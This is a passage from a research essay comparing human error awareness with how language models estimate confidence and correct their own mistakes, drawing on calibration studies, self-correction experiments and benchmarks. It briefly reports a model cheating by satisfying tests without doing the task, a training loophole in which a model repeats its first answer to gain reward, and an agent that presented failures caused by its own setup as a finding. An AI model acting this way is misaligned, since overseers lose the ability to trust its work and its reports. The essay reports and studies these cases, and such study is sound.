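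Bodily reactions could also help people notice errors. Klein and colleagues argue that the insula, a region folded into the side of the brain, contributes to error awareness by registering changes such as a slower heartbeat. If they are right, people with weaker bodily reactions should notice fewer of their mistakes. Dali and colleagues found more activity in the insula after noticed errors than after unnoticed ones. However, the bodily reactions could equally follow from noticing the error, and this comparison can't show which came first.

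Dali and colleagues also gave their participants questionnaires, which allow a rough check on whether people who are more sensitive to bad outcomes notice more errors. Participants who were more motivated to avoid bad outcomes noticed only slightly more errors, by an estimated 0.04 standard deviations for each standard deviation on the scale. Anxiety did not help predict how many errors people noticed. After noticed errors, participants with anxiety scores above the clinical cutoff had no more activity in the ACC or the insula than the other participants.

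These experiments separate detecting an error from being aware of it, but they don't separate either from affect. The patients with rostral ACC damage come closest, because that region is involved in emotion and they noticed their errors as well as other people did. But it is unknown whether their mistakes bothered them less. Other patients, such as those who have had part of the cingulate cortex cut to relieve pain, may be more informative.

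## 2017 to 2026: how machines estimate that they may be wrong

Steinhauser and Yeung treated error awareness in people as a judgement about how much evidence suggests that a response was wrong. Many computer systems make a comparable estimate by attaching a probability to each answer. This estimate is often available before anyone acts on the answer, so it can help prevent the consequences of a mistake. How useful it is depends partly on calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. In a well-calibrated system, answers given 80 percent confidence are right about 80 percent of the time.

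### Measuring calibration

Suppose a system answers 200 questions. It gives 100 of its answers 90 percent confidence and gets 70 of them right. It gives the other 100 answers 60 percent confidence and gets 60 right. To find the calibration error, we group the answers by confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

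**Calibration error = Σ (group's share of answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|**

The gap is 0.20 in the first group and zero in the second. Each group contains half the answers, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

The Brier score looks at each answer separately. If we count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the score is

**Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²**

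and lower scores are better. An answer given 90 percent confidence adds 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so the first group averages 0.25. The second group averages 0.24, which makes the overall score 0.245.

A system can have a calibration error of zero even if its confidence doesn't help identify which answers to distrust. The system in the example got 130 of the 200 answers right, so its calibration error would be zero if it gave every answer 65 percent confidence. Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, often with the AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. With its actual confidence levels, the system in the example scores about 0.55. The Brier score reflects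 both calibration and separation, and a system gets its best expected score by reporting its actual estimate of the chance that it is right.

### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose a system loses 10 points for an uncaught error and 2 points for each check, which would find and fix any error. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, leaving it unchecked loses 10 × (1 − *p*) points on average. This is more than 2 when *p* is below 0.8, so checking is worthwhile when confidence is below 80 percent.

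The system in the example would check answers with 60 percent confidence, because it would otherwise lose an average of 4 on each. It would not check answers with 90 percent confidence, because the expected loss appears to be only 1. But only 70 percent of those answers are right, so it loses an average of 3 on each, when it would have lost only 2 by checking.

Overconfidence is harmful here because it puts these answers above the threshold for checking. If the penalty for a check were 0.5, the threshold would be 95 percent. The system would then check everything, and the same overconfidence would do no harm. Real checks also miss some errors, which lowers the threshold.

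### Where a model's confidence comes from

Early work on calibration in modern neural networks mostly concerned classifiers, which sort images or other data into categories. A classifier computes a score for each category and converts the scores into probabilities. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that calibration had worsened even as the networks made fewer errors. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) recounts that larger networks also tended to be worse calibrated.

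Guo's group found that a simple remedy, temperature scaling, often worked best. It divides all the network's scores by one number, chosen using examples set aside in advance. If two categories have scores of 3 and 1, the network gives them probabilities of 88 and 12 percent. Dividing the scores by 2 changes the probabilities to 73 and 27 percent. The same category still has the highest probability, so the network becomes less confident without becoming less accurate.

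Language models, the systems behind chatbots, produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They assign a probability to every possible next token, and the probabilities of the tokens in an answer are the most direct way to estimate a model's confidence. However, these probabilities measure how likely the model is to produce that wording, which is not quite the same as how likely the answer is to be true. They are also misleading when the model reasons in writing first, because it has often written the answer down before giving it as the final answer, which makes repeating it almost certain.

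Users can also ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage, even with commercial models whose token probabilities are hidden. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used a related method in which a model receives one of its own answers and estimates the probability that the answer is correct.

Another way to estimate whether a model may be wrong is to ask it the same question several times and compare the answers, which can differ because models usually choose tokens partly at random. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Disagreement like this is a good warning of error, but agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right. When asked ten times how many Ds there are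 in "DEEPSEEK", the same model always answered 2 or 3, although the right answer is 1.

Finally, researchers can use a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They record the activations for many answers that they have marked as right or wrong, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. Kadavath's group trained a classifier to predict whether a model could answer a question. If 7 of 10 sampled answers to the question were right, the correct prediction was 0.7. Because the prediction is about the question, the model doesn't need to have settled on an answer.

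### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on questions about science, logic, reading and general knowledge. The models' stated confidence averaged 88 percent, and their accuracy averaged 79 percent. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam, where they got only 59 percent right, but mostly underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

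To vary difficulty without changing the type of question, the researchers gave the models a person's sex and minimum age and asked them to guess the age at which the person would die. The models also stated the chance that their guess would be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers took the real chance from American life tables.

| Guess must be within | Stated confidence | Real chance |
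|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34% | 10% |
| 20 years | 81% | 92% |

People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Some attribute human overconfidence to motives, such as the wish to think well of oneself, but Michael and colleagues prefer a statistical explanation. If confidence varies less with difficulty than accuracy does, it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. This applies to any system that judges difficulty imperfectly, so the effect isn't good evidence of a motive in people or in models.

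Five of the models were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering. On the life-expectancy task, their stated confidence correlated at 0.94 with the real chance, compared with 0.48 for the other models. Their calibration error was 0.04, compared with 0.15 for the others. The reasoning may have helped, but some of the other models were also smaller or older.

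ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 mostly newer models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some of these questions were nearly impossible to answer without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25 percent confidence gets an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103 each. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, although one volunteer says little about people in general.

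Five of the 15 models scored worse than the guesser, even though several had reasonable accuracy, because they were highly confident when they were wrong. This supports the researchers' argument that accuracy and calibration are different abilities. They also observe that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but this is weaker support because the top two Brier scores were equal to three decimal places. Claude Opus 4.6 tended to be underconfident on all four types of question. Underconfidence leads to unnecessary checks, but it is usually better than overconfidence when an error does much more harm than a check.

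### Rewarding models for admitting uncertainty

Kalai's group blames part of the overconfidence on how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20 percent chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by saying "I don't know". Developers who optimise models for such tests therefore also encourage guessing. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 50 percent.

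Ordinary training for reasoning has the same problem, since the model receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence as well, and subtracted a penalty based on the Brier score:

**Reward = outcome − (confidence − outcome)²**

If an answer has a 70 percent chance of being right, stating 100 percent confidence earns an average reward of 0.40, stating 90 percent earns 0.45, and stating 70 percent earns 0.49, so the honest report earns the most. The average reward for an honest report is *p*², where *p* is the chance that the answer is right, so better answers also earn more. A model can't gain by deliberately answering wrongly and stating zero confidence, because that earns 0.

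Some penalties that reward honesty lack this second property. With a logarithmic penalty, a model that gives an answer with a 50 percent chance of being right, and reports 50 percent confidence, would earn about −0.19 on average. It would score higher by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in it.

Damani and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then compared several sources of confidence on these questions and on six other sets of questions:

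| Source of confidence | Calibration error, trained task | AUROC, trained task | Calibration error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, after ordinary training | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Token probabilities | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Probe on activations | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Second model trained to predict errors | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Stated, after training with the penalty | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

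After ordinary training, the model was right 63 percent of the time. Its calibration error was 0.37, the same as if its confidence had been 100 percent on every answer. Token probabilities were much too high but separated right answers from wrong ones best, so a simple rescaling might have made them useful. The penalty reduced the calibration error to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point.

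The new tasks are a harder test, and they matter because users ask about things that training did not cover. The model trained with the penalty still did best on them, but its average gap of 21 percentage points is too large for anyone to trust its confidence. Ordinary training made the model's calibration on these tasks worse, raising the error from 0.40 to 0.46.

Newer methods build on the same idea. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence expressed during a model's reasoning, not just its confidence in the final answer. It is a separate question whether a training penalty could make an error bad for the model in any richer sense.

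### Activity inside the model that predicts errors

A model asked how confident it is might make up a number on the spot. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested this mainly in Gemma 3 27B, a Google model whose activations outsiders can record and change. The prompt contained a trivia question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request for confidence. A language model processes each token using only that token and earlier ones, so at the line break it has no information about the request that follows.

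Even so, the activations at the line break already contained information about confidence. When the researchers replaced them with activations from a question on which the model had been unsure, its stated confidence fell. Activations from another question on which it had been confident did not lower it. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10 percent of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38 percent. The model seems to evaluate its answer as soon as it finishes writing it, using more than the token probabilities.

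Neuroscientists call confidence first-order when it comes only from the signal that selected the answer. First-order confidence is always highest for the chosen answer, so a model with only this kind could never detect that its choice was wrong. Second-order confidence comes from a partly separate evaluation, which can disagree with the choice.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of second-order confidence in the same model. The model answered 76 percent of about 7,200 trivia questions correctly and then judged each of its answers. It accepted 98 percent of the right answers but also 68 percent of the wrong ones. The researchers then tried to predict which wrong answers it would reject. Token probabilities were no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.48), and stated confidence was moderately useful (0.74). The activations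 at the line break were much better predictors (0.89 or 0.96, depending on the analysis).

These figures measure how well the activations predict the model's verdict on a wrong answer, not how well they predict whether an answer is wrong. The model accepted about two thirds of its errors, so even a perfect prediction of its verdicts would miss those errors.

Other models make less use of such information when they state their confidence. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) state almost complete confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not they are right. The paper also cites Miao and Ungar, who found that a model represents the likelihood that its answer is right separately from the confidence it will state. A model that reports its confidence poorly may therefore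 still contain better information.

Models can also act on their confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first with four options and later with a fifth option to decline. The models tended to decline questions they had answered with low confidence in the first round. To test whether confidence caused this, the researchers added a pattern of activity typical of high confidence to Gemma's activations. Gemma then declined less often, and it declined more often when they added the opposite pattern.

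When the researchers told the models to answer only above a certain level of confidence, the models adjusted to that level, much as the checking rule requires. But even the instructions without a stated level told the models to avoid errors and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". A fifth model declined only 4 percent of the questions despite this warning, and the researchers left it out of the analysis. The experiment therefore shows that some models can use confidence to decide whether to answer, but not that they routinely do so without encouragement.

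### How much to trust one confident answer

Most benchmarks count whether a model gets a question right once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 models could answer easy questions correctly every time. Its 544 questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. To pass the strictest measure, a model must get all four variants right across repeated attempts (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

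The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When the exam required consistency, their scores averaged 86 percent and ranged from about 81 to 92 percent. The best models therefore usually could answer these questions but did not do so every time. Visual perception errors made up 73 percent of wrong answers, and more reasoning helped much less with these than with errors on text.

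The exam probably makes the models look less reliable than they are on easy questions in general, because its designers built the groups from questions that at least one leading model had already got wrong. They also did not measure confidence, so the results do not show whether the models were less sure of their wrong answers.

Even so, one right answer is weak evidence that a model will answer a close variant correctly. High average accuracy doesn't solve this problem. A model that is right 97 percent of the time and always states 97 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't reveal which 3 percent are wrong. If its errors were independent, it would fail more than half the time at a task that required 23 correct answers in a row.

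Whether to trust a single answer then depends on the stakes. If an error loses 10 points and checking loses 2, an answer with 97 percent confidence is not worth checking if the model is well calibrated. If an error loses 1,000 points, any answer with less than 99.8 percent confidence is worth checking, including this one. Asking again is often an easy way to check, particularly with a reworded question, because inconsistent errors tend to produce different answers. A model that makes the same mistake every time needs an outside check, such as a calculator or a reliable reference work.

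### Comparing models with people

The ERN and a model's confidence both carry information about possible errors, but they differ in what they predict, when they appear and what they draw on:

| | People in fast tasks | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What the signal predicts | Whether the last response was wrong | Whether an answer is right, or whether the model can answer at all |
| When it is available | ERN: 50–100 ms after the response; Pe: 200–500 ms; report: about 700 ms | Before, during or just after the answer, or on request |
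| What information it uses | Further processing of the stimulus, the command sent to the hand, the rules of the task | The question, the answer, what the model learned in training, and sometimes other sampled answers |

The errors also differ. Most errors in a flanker task are slips, whereas a model that gets a trivia question wrong often lacks the fact, more like a person guessing in a quiz. The failures in *Humanity's First Exam* are more like slips, since the best models could answer the questions on some attempts, though many of these failures came from misreading a picture rather than acting too soon.

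It would therefore be unfair to compare Gemma, which rejected 32 percent of its wrong trivia answers, with people in a flanker task, who notice most of their slips. A fairer comparison would be to give people and models the same questions and ask both to judge their own answers.

People and language models are more similar in how they evaluate an answer after giving it. Unlike people in Rabbitt and Vyas's account, a language model receives no further evidence about the question after answering, but it can then evaluate the question and answer together. Kumaran's group compares this to recognition, since a person who can't recall a name may still recognise that a suggested name is wrong. Dumsky's participants likewise identified errors without knowing the correct response, though by applying a rule.

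People and models can both change how much evidence they require before acting. People did so in response to Steinhauser and Yeung's payments, and models did so in response to instructions from Kumaran's group. In both cases, the estimate of a possible error is at least partly separate from the decision about what to do with it. Neither this similarity in function nor the differences between people and models are evidence about whether models feel anything about their errors.

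Researchers also have better tools for studying these signals in models than in people. In Gemma, they can replace the activity that follows an answer and observe how the model's stated confidence changes. They can't replace one person's ERN with another's, so most evidence about what the ERN does comes from correlations and from patients with brain damage.

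## 2023 to 2026: how language models correct their own errors

An estimate that an answer may be wrong is only useful if it leads to a better answer. Language models can revise their work in three ways, which differ mainly in what the revision has to go on:

| Procedure | What happens | What the revision can use |
|---|---|---|
| Revision on request | Someone asks the model to review a finished answer | The question and the answer, with nothing added |
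| Revision after an outside check | A test, proof checker or other tool examines the answer, and the model receives the result | A verdict from outside the model, and often a clue to what went wrong |
| Correction within a chain of reasoning | The model finds a mistake while it is still working and changes course | Whatever further working it writes before answering |

People call all of these self-correction, which caused confusion in 2023. Several papers had reported large gains from asking models to review their answers, but some of the gains came from experiments that used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising.

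### Asking a model to look again

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could correct their reasoning without outside feedback. A model answered a question, then went through up to two rounds of writing feedback on its answer and answering again with that feedback in view. In a comparison condition, the researchers stopped the process as soon as the model had the right answer.

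| Model and questions | First answers | After two reviews | Stopped once right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school arithmetic | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school arithmetic | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Accuracy fell after review in all four cases. When GPT-3.5 changed an arithmetic answer, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. The accuracy of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, fell from 62 to 36.5 percent on the arithmetic problems. The researchers tried three wordings of the request on GPT-4-Turbo, and none raised its accuracy above that of its first answers.

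A little algebra helps to explain why reviewing can backfire. If a model starts with accuracy *a*, fixes a share *f* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of its right ones, then

**Change in accuracy = (1 − a) × f − a × s**

GPT-4 answered 200 arithmetic problems and got 191 right. Suppose a review corrected a third of the 9 wrong answers and made 2 percent of the right ones wrong. The model would gain three correct answers and lose about four. At this level of accuracy, a model has to be about 21 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to make a right one wrong for the review to break even. A general request to review therefore helps a good model only if it can distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones very well.

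Stopping the process once the model is right makes *s* zero, so accuracy cannot fall. This inflates the results in the last column of the table, especially for the five-option multiple-choice questions about common sense. If GPT-3.5 had guessed at random among the remaining options after each wrong answer, two more guesses would have fixed half of its errors and raised its score to about 88 percent. It reached 89.7 percent. The gain on arithmetic is more impressive, because a random guess at a number is unlikely to be right.

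Another reported success came from unclear instructions. In an earlier study, revision had raised scores on a writing task from 44 to 67 percent, but the revision prompt contained a fuller explanation of the task than the original prompt. When Huang and colleagues gave the full explanation at the start, first attempts scored 82 percent and revision lowered the score to 75 percent.

Even when extra attempts help, reviewing may not be the best way to use them. Huang and colleagues had several copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's arithmetic and got 83 percent accuracy with nine responses. Taking the most common answer among nine separate responses gave 88 percent.

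All these models are now old, and the word "yet" in the paper's title acknowledges that later ones might do better. But the experiments set a standard for later work. Researchers who claim that a model corrects itself have to count the right answers it changes to wrong ones, and compare revision with other uses of the same amount of computing.

### Training a model to revise

Language models can be trained to revise their answers more successfully. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) started with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which also did worse after revising. It answered 52.6 percent of competition mathematics problems correctly at first, but only 41.4 percent after it was asked to revise.

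Training the model on written examples of successful corrections was not enough to fix this. The model tended to learn to repeat its first answer with little or no change. The examples also contained different mistakes from the ones the model made after training.

Reinforcement learning avoids the second problem, because the model practises on its own current mistakes. But simply rewarding a right final answer leaves a loophole. A model can earn the full reward by giving its best answer first and then repeating it, without learning to correct anything. Kumar and colleagues therefore began by training the revised answers while keeping the first answers close to what the model originally produced. They then rewarded both answers and added a bonus:

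**Bonus = α × (score of revised answer − score of first answer)**

A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Fixing an error adds a bonus of α, changing a right answer to a wrong one subtracts α, and leaving the answer as it was adds nothing.

After training, the model got 60.0 percent right at first and 64.4 percent after revising. It fixed a wrong answer on 5.8 percent of problems, up only slightly from 4.6 percent before training, and spoiled a right answer on 1.4 percent, down from 15.8 percent. So the model mainly learned to leave right answers alone, as the algebra above would suggest. This is still an improvement in error monitoring, because it requires some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

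### Checks from outside the model

A reliable outside check removes much of this difficulty. If a program passes all its tests, the model has no reason to change it, so it loses few right answers. If the program fails, the error message often shows the faulty line or the unexpected result, which makes the mistake easier to fix.

Proof checkers are the strictest example. Lean, a widely used one, accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. If a proof is rejected, Lean identifies the step that failed, and the model can revise the proof and resubmit it. Readers can rely on the version that Lean accepts, even though the model may have failed hundreds of times first. According to Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), an article about AI in physics, researchers confirmed recent AI results on quantum field theory and black holes either with Lean or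 by repeating the calculations independently.

Tests cover only the cases someone thought to include, and Lean can't verify whether a formal statement means what its author intended. The check can also be wrong, as a recent set of physics problems showed.

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from physicists and gave them to AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as web search and their own computer programs. Each problem would typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50.

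The researchers had at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. The physicists who had set those problems then rechecked their own solutions and found subtle errors, and Astra's answer matched the corrected solution in every case. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) gives an earlier score of nearly 90 percent, so these corrections may account for four or five problems.

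In these cases, the model provided the outside check and people made the corrections. The physicists had missed the mistakes in their own work until the model's separate solution gave a different answer. Because the answers were long numbers or sequences that nobody could easily guess, a mismatch showed where to look for a mistake, although it did not show who was wrong.

Rechecking only the disagreements could raise Astra's score but not lower it. If the model and a physicist had made the same mistake, nobody would have noticed. Such shared mistakes are unlikely to have been common because the answers are so hard to guess, so the result is probably close to right.

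Huxiu adds that the researchers showed Astra the human answers and that it stood by its own. GPT-3.5, by contrast, gave up many right answers when someone merely asked it to review them. To know whether Astra can tell when to change its answer, we would also need to see how it responds to correct objections. This set of problems offers little chance to test that, because Astra got only one of the 50 wrong.

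Faulty answer keys do not seem to be rare. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) describes an audit in which physicists at Yale regraded leading physics benchmarks. Published scores had suggested that the best models got about half or more of the hardest questions wrong. The physicists found that the models were close to the maximum score and that much of the apparent failure came from the evaluations. A model trained on a faulty key also loses reward for correct answers that the key marks as wrong.

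### Catching a mistake mid-solution

Reasoning models, which became common in 2025, can correct a mistake in their written working before anyone sees the answer, without a request or an outside check. Suppose pens come in packs of 6, a pack costs 4 euros, and the question is how much 42 pens cost. A model might write:

1. 42 divided by 6 is 8, so the customer needs 8 packs.
2. 8 packs at 4 euros each cost 32 euros.
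3. Check: 8 packs of 6 would be 48 pens, but the question asks for 42.
4. So the number of packs is wrong. 7 × 6 = 42, so the customer needs 7 packs.
5. 7 packs cost 28 euros.

The third step is useful because it checks the answer by multiplying back. If the model had repeated the division, it might well have written 8 again. Multiplying gives a number that the model can compare with the one in the question, and the two don't match. The model can't delete the wrong step, but each new token depends on everything written so far, so the contradiction can influence what comes next.

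Developers do not have to write such checks into the training. In the simplest version, the model produces many solutions to each problem, and each solution scores 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes everything in the solutions that score above average more likely and everything in those that score below average less likely.

Suppose a model makes a slip in 40 percent of its solutions. It happens to check its work in 10 percent of all solutions, and checking fixes 60 percent of the slips in those solutions without making any right answers wrong.

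- With a check, it is right 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 84 percent of the time.
- Without a check, it is right 60 percent of the time.
- Its average reward is 0.1 × 0.84 + 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.624.

Solutions with a check receive 0.216 more reward than average, and solutions without one receive 0.024 less. Checking therefore becomes more common, although nobody rewarded it directly. The difference from the average can be positive or negative, much like the prediction error in the reinforcement-learning theory of the ERN.

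By the same calculation, if the checks also changed half of the right answers to wrong ones, solutions with a check would be right only 54 percent of the time, and training would make checking rarer. The reward also couldn't strengthen checking if the model never checked at all.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained in roughly this way, rewarding only right answers and use of the required format. During training, the model's score on a demanding American mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. Its solutions became longer, and it increasingly stopped to re-examine earlier steps and try other approaches.

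In another 2025 experiment, Gandhi and colleagues trained two small models to combine given numbers into a target number, rewarding them for right answers. A Qwen model, which already tended to check its work and backtrack, improved much more than a Llama model that rarely did so. The Llama model caught up after the researchers gave it examples of checking and backtracking. Examples of these habits worked about as well when their final answers were wrong. Rewarding right answers thus seems to strengthen checking that a model already does at least occasionally, and models can pick up the habit from human writing.

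This kind of training also strengthens everything in a successful solution, including remarks that contributed nothing. A model may write "let me check" and then repeat its working without testing it, so such phrases are poor evidence that it has checked anything.

An agent has no particular reason to recheck its work when a mistake leads to results that look reasonable, as a wrong sign can. In the physics experiment, the agent running GLM 5.3, a Chinese open model, made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it through the rest. When it worked on the same problems without web access, it did not make this error and did better.

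### Errors that a model would catch elsewhere

A language model that can recognise a mistake may still miss it in its own work. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested this by placing the same errors either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, which the model then had to continue. Because the errors were identical, any difference between the two conditions has to come from the apparent source of the error.

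Tsui called this difference the self-correction blind spot. It averaged 64.5 percent across 14 models, which means that the models failed to correct roughly two thirds of the errors in their own answers that they could correct elsewhere. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent, which would bring the average down to about 7 percent. Since "Wait" contains no information about the problem, the models must already have been able to find most of these errors, and needed only something that made a correction likely to come next.

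Tsui attributed the blind spot largely to training data. Developers often train models on polished human-written answers, which seldom contain a mistake followed by a correction. A model trained to continue such answers learns to treat the text so far as probably right. Reinforcement learning exposes models to their own mistakes, which may be why reasoning models recover from them better.

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that training methods have reduced the problem but don't explain why producing text makes a model less likely to find the error in it, which is still an open question.

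An important limitation of the experiment is that Tsui planted the errors instead of using the models' own. A model that gets 42 ÷ 6 right every time can easily correct a planted 8. But models often make real errors because they lack a fact or misunderstand the question, and then they may miss the same error in anyone's work. The 64.5 percent therefore measures how often models fail to use an ability they have, not how many of their own errors they could catch.

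Newer models show related problems in longer tasks. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on work that the research group Epoch AI normally gives to its staff. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the other models' abilities, missing that its own setup had caused them.

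A follow-up in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six recent models, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, met the standard for employees. In research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

This preference may be another blind spot, but a simpler possible explanation is that the models have poor judgement in general. Someone with poor judgement about charts will draw a cluttered chart and also think it looks good. To find out whether models favour their work because it is theirs, researchers could present it as another system's output, or present another system's equally weak work as the model's own. If the ratings didn't change, the problem would be the models' general judgement.

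Either way, these results fit with Astra's success in physics. Models correct themselves best when the task includes a way to show that they are wrong. The physics problems had definite answers, and an agent could test a formula by calculating some values with a program. A program can't determine whether an experiment is worth running or which result is the most important. Sous also observes that models in research projects drift, make inconsistent choices and forget what they have already established.

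An obvious remedy is to have a second reviewer check the model's answer. Tsui's results suggest that a model may find more errors if someone pastes its answer into a new conversation and presents it as a user's work. This is easy to do, but it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks, and a reviewer with similar training may share the model's misconceptions.

### What the comparison with people supports

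Rabbitt and Vyas proposed that people catch slips because the brain keeps processing the stimulus after the hand has moved. A reasoning model does something comparable when it writes "8 packs", multiplies back to check, and gets a result that disagrees with its earlier answer.

The models Tsui tested corrected many more errors when one word was added, much as people report more errors when payments encourage them to. A model that corrects few errors may therefore still be good at detecting them.

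Success rates are much harder to compare, because people in fast tasks mostly make slips, while many of GPT-4's arithmetic errors probably came from misunderstanding the problem. The physicists who missed their own errors are more like models in this respect, though nobody knows how many errors they caught before submitting their solutions.

Developers can specify every procedure in this section with prompts, test results and rewards for right answers, none of which includes a term for distress. A system can therefore correct many of its errors without being designed to feel bad about them, though this doesn't show how people correct theirs.

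Whether models represent failure as something bad is a separate question. They might learn to do so from human writing even if no developer intended it. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for representations of emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, such as "calm" or "desperate", and identified a pattern of internal activity for each one. The patterns also appeared in other situations that would normally provoke the emotion, and they affected what the model did. Adding the "hostile" pattern while the model read about an activity made it less likely to choose that activity, and adding the "blissful" pattern made it more likely. Emotion patterns also influenced how often the model cheated by satisfying a test without doing the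 task, which is one way to respond to a problem it can't solve. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), mentions that models may apologise for mistakes and appear frustrated when they struggle. The researchers stress that none of this implies that the model feels anything, and they found no lasting emotional state in its activity, only patterns tied to the passage it was processing. A comment from Stanford's Luo Lab calls it debatable whether such findings can teach us about emotion in brains. The findings show that a model's representations of negative emotions can change its behaviour, but not that it needs them to correct itself. To test that, researchers would have to suppress the patterns and see whether the model still caught its mistakes.

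## The arguments over whether error monitoring needs errors to feel bad

Language models correct some of their errors although nobody designed them to feel anything, and people stop many wrong movements without being aware of them. Someone who thinks error monitoring requires errors to feel bad can accept both facts but reply that these are limited kinds of correction, and that an agent has to be bothered by its mistakes to monitor them properly. Whether this reply works depends on what being bothered by a mistake adds to detecting it and acting on it.

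### Four things that monitoring might need

Error monitoring might need any of these, each more demanding than the one before:

- **An error signal.** Something in the system differs between errors and correct responses.
- **A negative evaluation.** The system treats the error as something to stop, fix or avoid.
- **Badness for oneself.** The system represents the error as making things worse for itself.
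- **Felt distress.** The error is unpleasant to experience.

Error monitoring might require a signal that an error has occurred, a negative evaluation of the error, or a bad feeling about it, and an argument for one of these does not establish the next. Suppose a printing company uses a camera to find misprinted stamps and destroys them. A dealer could use the same camera to find misprints and keep them, because collectors pay more for them. The signal is identical, but only the printing company treats a misprint as bad. A system that corrects errors therefore needs a negative evaluation as well as a signal, at least in the minimal sense that the signal leads to a correction.

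A proofreader on a fixed fee may correct a misspelt name in a stranger's thesis. She treats the spelling as wrong, but she would lose nothing by missing it, so she need not represent it as bad for herself. Someone who notices a wrong figure on her own tax form may well represent the mistake as bad for herself, because it would cost her 500 euros, but she can still correct it calmly.

The word-sorting experiments show only that people evaluate errors negatively. The startle experiments come closer to showing that people treat errors as bad for themselves, but neither kind of experiment can establish that people feel distress.

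### Why distress might be necessary

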